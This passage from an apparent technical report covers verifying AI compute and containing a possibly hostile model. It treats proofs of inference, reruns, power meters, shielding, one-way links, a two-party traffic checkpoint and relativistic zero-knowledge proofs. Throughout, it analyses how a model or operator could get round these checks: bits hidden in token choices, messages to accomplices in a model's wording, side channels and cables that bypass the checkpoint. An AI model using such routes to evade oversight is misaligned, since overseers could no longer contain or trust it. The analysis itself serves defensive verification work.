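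## Why proof of a correct result is not proof of isolation

Seals can show that nobody altered the cluster during the week, but not what the machines computed. Researchers have developed several ways to check the computation, and some are now fast enough for large language models. People can easily mistake these checks for evidence of isolation, because proof that the computer did what the operator said seems to imply that it did nothing else.

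A verifier might want to know that the result is correct, that the machines computed nothing else, or that nothing else left. Each can be true when the others are false:

| What happened in the cluster | Correct result | No other computing | Nothing else left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave the right answer while a second program ran and sent its results abroad | Yes | No | No |
| Only the approved program ran, but a memory fault spoiled the answer and a spliced cable carried a copy of the traffic out of the building | No | Yes | No |
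| The operator trained a secret model and invented the answer, but the building let nothing else out | No | No | Yes |

For containment, the verifier needs the property in the last column. Checking that the result is correct is still useful because it would show, for example, that the operator of an encrypted model ran the safety test.

### Proving that an answer came from a particular model

A proof of computation convinces the verifier that a program produced a certain output, without the verifier having to run the program. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing else from it, such as the model's weights. For a language model, the procedure is roughly this:

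1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, *W*.
2. The two sides agree on the input, *x*, and a seed, *r*. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and the seed fixes the random numbers.
3. The operator runs the model, gets the output *y*, and records every number computed along the way.
4. The operator commits to that record and produces a proof that the numbers obey the model's arithmetic, so that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the model's whole calculation.
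5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the input, the seed and the output.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing, because a random test can expose an error anywhere in the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that

(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 51),

where the slash separates the rows. The last number should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies them by the second matrix, which gives 28 and 38. Multiplying those by the first matrix gives 104 and 236. If the claim were true, multiplying 2 and 3 by the claimed product would give the same pair, but it gives 104 and 239.

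A wrong product almost never passes the test if the random numbers come from a large range. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a trillion. Full proof systems extend the idea so that the verifier needs only commitments to the matrices.

Until recently these proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster system and Anthropic's FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge. Proving is still slow on ordinary processors, as *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found with GPT-2.

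| Source | Model | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 32 processor threads | 526 s for 16 tokens |
| Solberg, on Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | 1 H100 | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches |

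A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as reading the text normally. Both slowdowns are much smaller than the 12,000-fold slowdown that Jayashankar and colleagues measured for homomorphic encryption. Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds per 512-token challenge for models with up to 13 billion parameters, while a full training run can involve trillions of tokens.

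The faster systems make compromises. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whose most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Song's system works with the model as companies normally run it, but it checks only a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

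### What a valid proof leaves out

Two clusters could be identical except that one contains a radio transmitter that broadcasts the model's weights. If both run the same model on the same input with the same seed, they get the same output and the same record of intermediate numbers, so both operators can produce a valid proof that the result is correct.

A proof system is sound if nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement. Soundness doesn't help here because the statement being proved, *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), is true of both clusters. A better proof system wouldn't help either, because the equation doesn't include the transmitter.

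The operator doesn't have to produce the proof on the cluster. Song writes that his system proves a statement about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". The operator could run the model with an open internet connection on Monday and compute a valid proof in another building on Tuesday.

In *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) describes her team's work to develop zero-knowledge proofs that an AI chip ran the promised computation. She also warns that someone who eavesdrops on the chip might be able to extract the model's weights, even if the user's data is encrypted.

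The proof is itself an extra output. Sable's is about 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens and FlashProve's is about 19 megabytes, while the approved answer might be a single word. Zero-knowledge proofs also depend on random numbers that the operator chooses, so the verifier can't rule out a message hidden in the proof. It would be safer to check the proof on a trusted machine inside the boundary and release only the verdict.

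### Repeating the work

A verifier who is allowed to see the model can repeat some of the work and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if 1% of the records are false, about 460 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. As with random scans for hardware Trojans, a single false record would probably go undetected. Checking a text is typically three to five times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the recorded tokens in parallel.

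The difficulty is that two honest runs may not match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

A GPU may change the order in which it adds numbers depending on the batch size, the number of requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally high-scoring tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same model on the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

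Their solution has two parts. The verifier feeds the recorded text back into the model, so that one different token can't affect the later comparisons, and it uses the operator's seed. A common way to choose a token is to give every candidate *i* the score

*s*(*i*) = *l*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*),

where *l*(*i*) is the model's rating of the token, *g*(*i*) is a random number from the seed, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The token with the highest score wins. The verifier recomputes the scores and measures how far the recorded token falls below the winner. If "river" scores 7.31, "lake" 7.30 and "piano" 2.10, rounding could easily explain a recorded "lake", but not a recorded "piano".

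In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect an operator who had stored the weights with only 4 bits each to save money. Subtler changes were harder to detect. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, but it could when the verifier used the same set-up as the operator.

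*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Repeated runs matched in every bit if they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of the model between GPUs. The exceptions came from routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need the same chips.

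Another approach is to write GPU software whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to Cankaya, the company Thinking Machines did this and lost about 20% of the GPU's output, and DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models. In the test case, the operator can keep the set-up fixed for a week and log the batch sizes, so it is realistic to require an exact match.

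### How much a recorded answer could hide

If the verifier has to accept small differences, a tampered server could use them to hide information. Rinberg and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much, which doesn't depend on the attacker's method. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, the choice between them can convey at most log₂ *n* bits. Where only one token is acceptable, the limit is zero. If a 100-token answer has 98 positions that allow one token and two that allow two, the limit for the whole answer is 2 bits, or 0.02 bits per token.

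They measured this on answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the maximum was left. The maximum is about 16 bits per token, for a server that can choose freely from the whole vocabulary, so the limit is about 0.08 bits per token. (The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but its abstract gives 1%.)

A thief who could otherwise copy out a model in a day would need more than 200 days. But a 128-bit encryption key would fit in 1,600 tokens, or about 1,200 words.

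The limit holds only under several conditions:

- The server has no side channels, such as timing.
- A secure log contains every message that enters or leaves.
- The verifier's computer runs the correct code and is not itself an exit.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which messages the verifier will check.
- The attacker can't influence the random numbers used to choose tokens.

The conditions about side channels and the log assume most of what the verifier in the test case is trying to establish. The limit applies only to the text of the answers and depends on everything else being isolated. Rinberg and colleagues also note that prompts designed by an attacker might leave more room for hidden information than ordinary ones.

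Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how hard it is to turn such a check into an alarm. Honest reruns disagreed on between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model. An alarm that used the 2025 rule and went off at the first "dangerous" token would have flagged at least 98% of honest servers within 250 responses. (The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.)

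Their own method adds up evidence across responses and gave no false alarms in the tests. It caught every tampered server that did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 responses. But it often missed servers that knew the seed and leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token or less.

Exact reproduction would largely solve this problem. If the verifier can match the run bit for bit, it accepts only one token at each position, so a tampered server has no choice of tokens to exploit.

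None of this stops the model itself from hiding a message in its output. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. If an untrusted model words its answer to pass a message to an accomplice, an honest rerun will produce the same wording and the check will pass. A zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness, because the suspicious wording is the model's correct output. Keeping the output small is still the best protection against a hostile model.

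### Looking for spare capacity

Other methods try to show that the machine had no room for hidden work. In 2019, Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo published a way to establish that a computer's memory contains only what the verifier put there. The verifier sends random numbers, which the computer must combine with the contents of its memory in a long calculation. Gligor and Woo proved the minimum time and memory this calculation needs. If the right answer arrives in the minimum time, the computer had no room for a hidden program. The proof requires no secret keys or computational assumptions.

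The test requires the verifier to know the machine's exact speed and memory. An operator could keep a hidden program and still answer in time by secretly installing a faster processor or extra memory, or by getting help from another computer, which is a serious problem in a cluster. The result also applies only to the moment of the test, so it could help show that the machines were clean at the start of the week, but not what happened afterwards.

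For AI clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating part of the declared work and separately measuring how much computing the chips did in total. If the declared work accounts for all of that computing, none is left for hidden work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how well a power meter could supply that total. But the energy needed for one operation depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. As a toy example, suppose a machine can do 100 operations a day and the operator declares 50. If an honest operation can use anything from 8 to 10 units of energy, the verifier has to accept any reading up to 500. An operator who does the declared work for 400 units has 100 left for hidden operations. In a lower-energy format, these might use 4 units each, so 25 of them would fit, a quarter of the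 machine's capacity.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is calculated for the declared number format, and the hidden work may use a faster one. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a way to schedule the work that would hide at least 41%. Under the strictest restrictions they considered, which include letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

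These figures assume that the verifier can trust the meter and that the declared work really ran. Baker and colleagues list several ways an operator could exaggerate the work, such as claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, or submitting code with useless steps and then skipping them. They consider the useless steps the hardest to deal with. Zero-knowledge proofs may not solve this problem, since "hollow" models, described in work that Kimpson and colleagues cite, can pass such proofs with little computation.

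In the test case, a limit of 5.9% would leave the equivalent of about ten hours of the whole cluster's work, far more than is needed to leak data. Even a limit of zero would not prove isolation, because a spliced cable can carry data out without using any of the cluster's computing power.

### The approved answer in the test case

If the operator committed to the model before the week began, and the verifier has received a valid proof or repeated the run exactly, the verifier can be confident that this model produces the approved answer from this input and seed. The verifier can also be confident that the operator's staff did not slip a message into the wording afterwards and that a tampered server added nothing to the answer.

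This supports part of the premise about hidden messages in the record, one of the four premises in the argument for isolation, but it doesn't help with the premises about exits. If an unlisted cable had carried the weights out on Wednesday, the answer would still be correct and the rerun would still match. Similarly, rerunning the transcripts of Anthropic's security tests could have confirmed that Claude wrote them, but not that the tests were cut off from the internet.

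*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore combines these checks with a physical barrier. It proposes isolating the operator's computers so that all their traffic passes through the verifier's recorder. The verifier would then pick outputs at random and ask the operator to show that an approved computation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less room in the outputs for the results of undeclared work. To protect secrets, the two sides could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that one of them controls, or use a zero-knowledge proof.

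The scheme can only account for traffic that reaches the recorder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder that hashes the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring both sides to trust any one processor.

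## Physical barriers and monitored exits

A recorder on the cluster's links is useful only if a barrier blocks every other communication channel. Physical barriers are attractive because they act on a signal regardless of which program produced it.

### Air gaps and shielding

Information needs something physical to carry it out of a computer, such as an electric current, a radio wave, a sound or a disk that someone removes. An air gap takes away network cables and radio links, the carriers built for communication. That leaves side effects of the machine's operation, which are mostly weak and fade with distance. In open space, for example, a radio signal is a hundred times weaker at 100 metres than at 10. Researchers have shown that signals can still cross air gaps, mostly at low rates, although purpose-built equipment has reached millions of bits per second.

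Electromagnetic shielding surrounds the computer with metal. A radio wave drives currents in the metal, which reflect part of the wave and turn much of the rest into heat. Engineers measure a shield by comparing the power that a receiver picks up with and without it:

attenuation in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with the shield).

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, reports that some existing enclosures weaken signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold reduction in power, so one ten-billionth of the power gets through. By the survey's figures, a millimetre of mild steel would absorb more than 1,200 decibels at 800 megahertz, but real enclosures are weaker because they need doors, cables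 and air vents.

Even 100 decibels does not guarantee silence. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest rate at which a signal can carry information through noise:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. Suppose a receiver outside the room would pick up a millionth of a watt without a shield. The band is one megahertz wide, and the only noise is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts from the receiver's own heat.

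| Shielding | Signal at the receiver | Greatest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ watts | 28 million bits per second |
| 100 decibels | 10⁻¹⁶ watts | about 35,000 bits per second |
| 120 decibels | 10⁻¹⁸ watts | about 350 bits per second |

The first 100 decibels make the signal ten billion times weaker but the rate only 800 times lower, because the rate depends on a logarithm. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, each further 10 decibels cuts the rate about tenfold. Real equipment never quite reaches these theoretical limits, but even the lowest would allow 26 megabytes in a week.

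The verifier can also raise the noise. MIRI proposes jammers that fill the enclosure with random radio noise the operator can't predict or cancel. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the signal that gets through must be about 62 decibels (roughly 1.5 million times) weaker than the noise. Metal and jamming can each provide part of that difference.

### Official standards

Governments already have standards for rooms that must not leak information. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 covers rooms where staff handle secret intelligence, and NSA 94-106 is a specification for shielded enclosures. Manufacturers also sell power-line filters tested against the specifications of TEMPEST, the code name for work on the stray signals that equipment gives off. Those specifications are classified, so a verifier from a rival state could not read them, and a certificate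 would give it little assurance. The verifier could instead put a transmitter inside the room and measure how much of the signal gets out.

Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the standards mostly serve an owner who is guarding secrets inside the room. Such an owner will keep the door shut, but in the test case the owner may want something to get out. The equipment is also hard to obtain in quantity, since makers of TEMPEST-grade filters assemble and test them mostly by hand.

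### One-way optical links

A one-way link, also called a data diode, carries data in only one direction. In the optical version, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser, so it can't send anything back. Cankaya's design adds an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. Splitters on the link would also let an observer detect any light travelling backwards.

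A one-way link into the cluster doesn't weaken containment. The verifier in the test case could use one to send in a nonce or a question without giving the model a way to reply. An outward link stops outsiders from interfering with the cluster, but the model can send anything through it, so somebody still has to check what comes out.

### A checkpoint between two parties that distrust each other

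The obvious way to check an exit is to put a monitoring device on it, but then someone has to own the device. The verifier can't rely on one that the operator built, and the operator fears that the verifier's device would steal its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, proposes a checkpoint that both could accept. It works like this:

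1. Every link between the cluster and the outside world passes through the checkpoint, called a Secure Gateway Device. A large data centre could use several.
2. A component called an active warden normalises the traffic. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with details such as connection numbers. Some of these can take many different values without affecting the content, so the choice of value could hide a message. The warden overwrites them.
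3. The warden also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
4. A hash processor computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the full data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it against the hashes and repeat the computation that supposedly produced it.

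If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator has failed the check.

The design aims to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden computations out of the cluster. It does not prevent the computations themselves, on the assumption that they are of little use to someone who never sees the results.

### Random numbers that neither side chooses

When the warden overwrites a header field, the new value has to be random. Fixed values would be easy to check, but predictable connection numbers make it easier for an attacker to hijack a connection. If either side chose the values alone, it could hide messages in them.

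The two sides therefore generate the numbers together. Each picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it. When both commitments are public, both sides reveal their strings and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Operator's string | 0110 |
| Verifier's string | 1011 |
| Number the warden uses | 1101 |

The result is random as long as one of the strings is random and stays secret until both sides have committed. Without the commitments, whichever side revealed last could choose its string after seeing the other and get any result it wanted. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so packets don't have to wait.

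Encryption keys raise the same problem if the cluster encrypts its internal traffic, because an operator who can choose the keys freely can hide information in them. The paper suggests that the two sides could generate keys in the same way.

### What it means to trust the physics

A passive tap is an optical splitter that copies the light in a fibre without using a processor. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused side by side, so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. An equal split gives each branch half the power, a loss of 3 decibels. The splitter has no program, so nobody can instruct it to leave out certain messages.

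The checkpoint uses splitters to let each side watch the parts it distrusts:

| Part | Task | How a side that distrusts it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Overwrites headers and fixes the timing | Both sides see its output and compare it with the agreed random numbers |
| Verifier's hash processor | Hashes the contents | The operator gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Operator's re-timer | Sends the hashes on at regular times | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |

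The operator's re-timer is included because the verifier's hash processor handles the operator's secret data and could leak it to the verifier by sending hashes slightly early or late. The re-timer removes any such signal, and the verifier can check that it hasn't altered the hashes themselves.

Optical isolators let the operator watch the hash link without being able to send anything into the verifier's branch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes this as placing the root of trust in physics. More precisely, the two sides no longer have to agree on a processor that both trust, but each still has to trust its own processors, and both have to trust a few glass optical components.

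A fused splitter is easier to check than a shared chip. According to Cankaya's system overview, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An inspector can examine a fused splitter under a microscope. If that isn't enough, either side could remove a splitter without notice and take it to a laboratory.

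But the physics covers only what happens inside the splitter. The verifier also relies on a computational assumption about the hash function, on its own equipment to read the light correctly, and on an inspection to show that the component is a plain splitter. The design therefore ranks with claims that rest on physical laws and an inspected set-up.

### Privacy and storage

Hashes are bad at hiding short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a language model's vocabulary and see which one matched. The paper calculates that one specialised chip could test every plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

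Larger groups also save storage, but each check takes more work. In the extreme case of one hash a month, the operator would have to reproduce the whole month's traffic for a single check.

Storage is affordable even with very wasteful settings. The operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre.

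### How much could still get through

The largest remaining leak is in the content of the outputs. As Rinberg and colleagues found, a verifier who has to tolerate small differences when repeating a language model's work leaves a tampered server some room to hide information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* rounds this to 0.1 bits per token and applies it to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each writing 2,000 tokens per second:

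200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second.

At 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about 2.3 days to leave. This is a worst case in which every GPU is always busy and the attacker controls every output. The operator could also send information by pretending that equipment had failed, but the paper puts that at only about one kilobit a day, roughly one three-billionth of what the outputs could carry.

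Exact reproduction would close most of this gap, and Cankaya showed that it is possible if the operator logs the batch sizes. To counter feigned failures, the verifier could check the record for unusual failure rates, and the warden could add fake failures of its own to obscure the signal.

The figure of 40 megabits per second also depends on an enormous amount of output. At the same rate per token, a tampered server could hide at most 100 bits in a 1,000-token answer.

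The paper describes preventing the escape of even single bits as "likely futile". Accepting such small leaks is reasonable if the goal is to stop a state from secretly using a data centre, because the results of large computations are usually large. It is a serious limitation for containment, where one bit can be a signal to an accomplice.

### No test in hardware so far

When the design appeared in April, it had been tested only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. The June version still says the set-up needs empirical validation, and nobody appears to have published a hardware test since.

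The separate parts are more mature. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and researchers have used a programmable switch to build an active warden that works at 100 gigabits per second. The paper estimates that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. The demonstration might need only one AI server, one checkpoint and one server to check the results.

A demonstration could show that the parts work together, but it would give less evidence of how well they withstand an attack. The paper therefore also calls for specialists in computer and physical security to try to defeat the design.

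### MIRI's low-trust design

Cankaya's system overview, an undated working paper from MIRI, places a similar checkpoint inside a complete system for verifying an agreement between rival states. Cankaya is also the lead author of the Oxford paper, so the similarity between the two designs is not independent support for either.

The system has three main requirements:

- *Physical security comes first.* Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state through seals or similar devices alone. The system therefore assumes that people, cameras or sensors guard the equipment while it is in use.
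- *It must fit existing hardware.* States may not have years to wait for new chips. Cankaya wants to install the system within weeks or months, from parts that companies already make, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%.
- *No chip needs the trust of both sides.* Each side relies on its own chips and checks the other's outputs. The only parts that both must trust are simple ones without any logic, such as splitters, isolators and enclosures.

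The system also includes the secure facility that the Oxford design assumes. At least three separate computers would stand in a small isolated room inside the operator's data centre, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would receive the same data, repeat the computation and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differed, nothing would leave the room and an investigation would begin.

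Repeating an AI computation takes powerful chips that neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the result that the operator claimed. A small trusted computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A compromised chip could not simply copy the claimed result, because it would not have it.

Taps can be much simpler than these computers. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap may be simple enough to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and the complicated checks happen elsewhere.

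The system overview is unfinished. It includes a request for corrections and describes its section on possible attackers as underdeveloped. It does not yet settle how to install the taps securely or power them.

### The premise that there is no other exit

Both designs depend on the checkpoint being the only way out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* says that this "requires robust physical monitoring that we do not address". An operator who can run a second cable around the checkpoint can bypass it, however secure it is.

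Cankaya's system overview lists what that monitoring would involve. Guards and sensors would continuously watch:

- who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch;
- the cables of the taps and sensors;
- the perimeter of the building;
- unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers.

Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. They would treat every chip made by the other side as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

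Relying on guards brings people into the trusted computing base. An operator could bribe a guard, and a guard working for the verifier could steal the operator's secrets. The usual remedy is to mix guards from different organisations or countries so that they watch one another, much as shares of a secret can be divided among rival states.

Cankaya also wrote MIRI's survey, which is meant to cover the exits that a guard can't see. It sorts them by what carries the signal: radio waves and light, sound, electric currents, and objects that people carry. Cankaya argues that the list is finite and that defences can cover all of it, but acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites readers to challenge it.

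Despite Lampson's doubts about listing covert channels, a list of physical carriers is more promising than a list of software tricks, because every trick must use one of the carriers. But each carrier can take many forms, and a defence against one form may miss another.

The survey's example puts eight racks of AI servers inside a sheet-steel enclosure with these defences:

- Ducts for air, water and cables turn at least two right angles, because radio waves and ultrasound pass poorly around corners.
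- Filters on the power cables block high frequencies. They have to let low frequencies through, since the power itself arrives that way, so the verifier adds noise there.
- Cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound travelling along the pipe and would expose a hidden cable.
- A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills through it from below.

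Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimates come from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype of the whole arrangement.

Thorough inspections are especially expensive. Taking apart ten $4 million racks could destroy $40 million of equipment. If one of a hundred racks contained a hidden transmitter, inspecting ten would have a 10% chance of finding it.

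### Deterring a state and containing a model

These designs assume the operator will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is low. This makes the verifier's task much easier, because the operator has to evade every guard, sensor and inspection each time it cheats, and may lose the whole agreement if it is caught once.

The risk of detection may not deter a hostile model. Once the model has sent out a copy of itself or a message to an accomplice, an alarm comes too late. To contain the model, the barrier has to block the signal or trigger a response before enough of the signal has escaped to be useful.

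The amount of leakage MIRI will accept reflects the same difference. MIRI aims to keep covert channels to a few kilobits per second, a rate low enough to frustrate most secret uses of a data centre. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each would take more than three years. But in the one week of the test case, the same channel could carry 378 megabytes, enough for a small model or a detailed set of instructions. A 128-bit key would take less than a thirtieth of a second.

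A model has fewer ways to break isolation than an operator does. It can't lay a cable or hide a transmitter in a server without help. If the operator is honest, the model can use only the ordinary parts of the machines. According to MIRI's survey, the most important exits in that case are likely to be stray radio signals and the power lines. Shielding and filters reduce leakage through both. Physical barriers are therefore most convincing to an honest operator who fears the model.

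### A guarded week in the test case

The test case needs a much simpler exit than a commercial data centre does, because only one answer has to leave. The verifier could inspect the cluster, enclose it in a shielded room, install a one-way link for incoming data and send all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint. Guards from both sides would stay for the week. Afterwards, the verifier could check the entire record instead of a random sample, since it should contain only the approved answer.

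Instead of using an outgoing link, one person from each side could read the answer from a screen at an agreed time and copy it onto paper. The two sides would then not need to normalise packets, and the wording of the answer would be the main place left to hide a message.

Showing that only the approved answer left requires four premises, and the checkpoint supports two of them well. It records everything that passes through the known exit, and the record is authentic because both sides receive the same hashes as the traffic passes. The third premise is that the traffic carries no hidden messages. Repeating the computation helps establish this, except for messages that the model itself put there. The fourth, that the verifier knows every exit, depends on the shielding, guards and inspections.

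Other proposals for verifying AI agreements also depend heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, cameras and technical checks to be enough for known facilities, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. A shutdown would stop a forbidden training run, but it would not bring back a model that had already left the facility.

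A barrier around one building cannot rule out that the operator ran another copy of the model elsewhere. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which searched public sources and satellite images for large facilities only and located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A copy of a single model could run on a few of the remaining chips.

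## Guarantees from the speed of light and quantum mechanics

One kind of isolation needs no wall. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres per second in empty space, so two stations 300 metres apart can't influence each other in less than

300 ÷ 299,792,458 ≈ 0.000001 seconds,

or one microsecond. A hidden radio, an unlisted cable or a channel nobody has thought of makes no difference, because its signal would arrive too late. For that microsecond, the verifier doesn't need a list of exits.

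### Two provers who cannot talk

Cryptographers wanted this for a reason unrelated to containment. Most zero-knowledge proofs use commitments, which usually rest on a computational assumption. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, pointed out that people knew only a few candidates for the hard problems such cryptography needs. They replaced the assumption with a second prover. (Three of the four also helped to show, in the same year, how to compute on secret shares.)

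The two provers may have unlimited computing power and may agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin, like suspects whom police question in separate rooms. Together they can give a zero-knowledge proof of any statement in NP, the class of statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly.

The 1988 proof assumes separate rooms. In 1999, Adrian Kent's *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment* used relativity to enforce the separation. Mayers, Lo and Chau had already proved that quantum mechanics alone can't provide a commitment that is secure against unlimited computing power.

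Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, used a simple commitment of this kind. Here is an example in arithmetic that wraps around at 7:

1. The provers agree beforehand on the value they will commit to, 2, and a secret random number, 4.
2. The verifier's first station sends the first prover a random number, 3.
3. The first prover returns 3 × 2 − 4 = 2.
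4. At the other station, the second prover opens the commitment by revealing the value 2 and the secret 4.
5. The verifier checks that 3 × 2 = 2 + 4.

The first prover's reply doesn't reveal the value, because every possible value fits exactly one secret. To claim that the value was 1, the second prover would have to give the secret as 1, since 3 × 1 = 2 + 1. But it can't work out that secret without the verifier's 3, which hasn't had time to reach it.

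A bit commitment that relies on the speed of light stops being binding once light has had time to carry the information needed to cheat from one site to the other. *Secure Classical Bit Commitment using Fixed Capacity Communication Channels*, Kent's follow-up, explains that the two sides must keep exchanging messages to sustain the commitment. In 2016, a team including researchers in Geneva sustained one for 24 hours.

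### The experiments

Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues were the first to carry out such a proof, in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020). Their provers showed that they could colour a network of 588 points with three colours so that no two linked points matched. The method applies more widely because any statement in NP can be written as a colouring problem of this kind.

The provers agree on two lists that give each point a number from 0 to 2. Adding a point's two numbers, modulo 3, gives its colour, but one list alone reveals nothing. In each round, each of the verifier's two stations names a link and a list, and the prover there has to give the numbers at both ends of the link. The verifier can then make one of two checks:

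- If the stations named the same link but different lists, the verifier adds the answers. For example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the colours 0 and 1, which differ as they should.
- If the stations named the same list and their links share a point, both provers must give the same number for that point. This stops them from inventing answers.

Neither prover knows which check the verifier is running, because that depends on the question asked at the other station. The provers also change their lists and shuffle the colours every round, so the verifier never learns the colouring.

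| Experiment | Distance | Time light needs | Slowest reply | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
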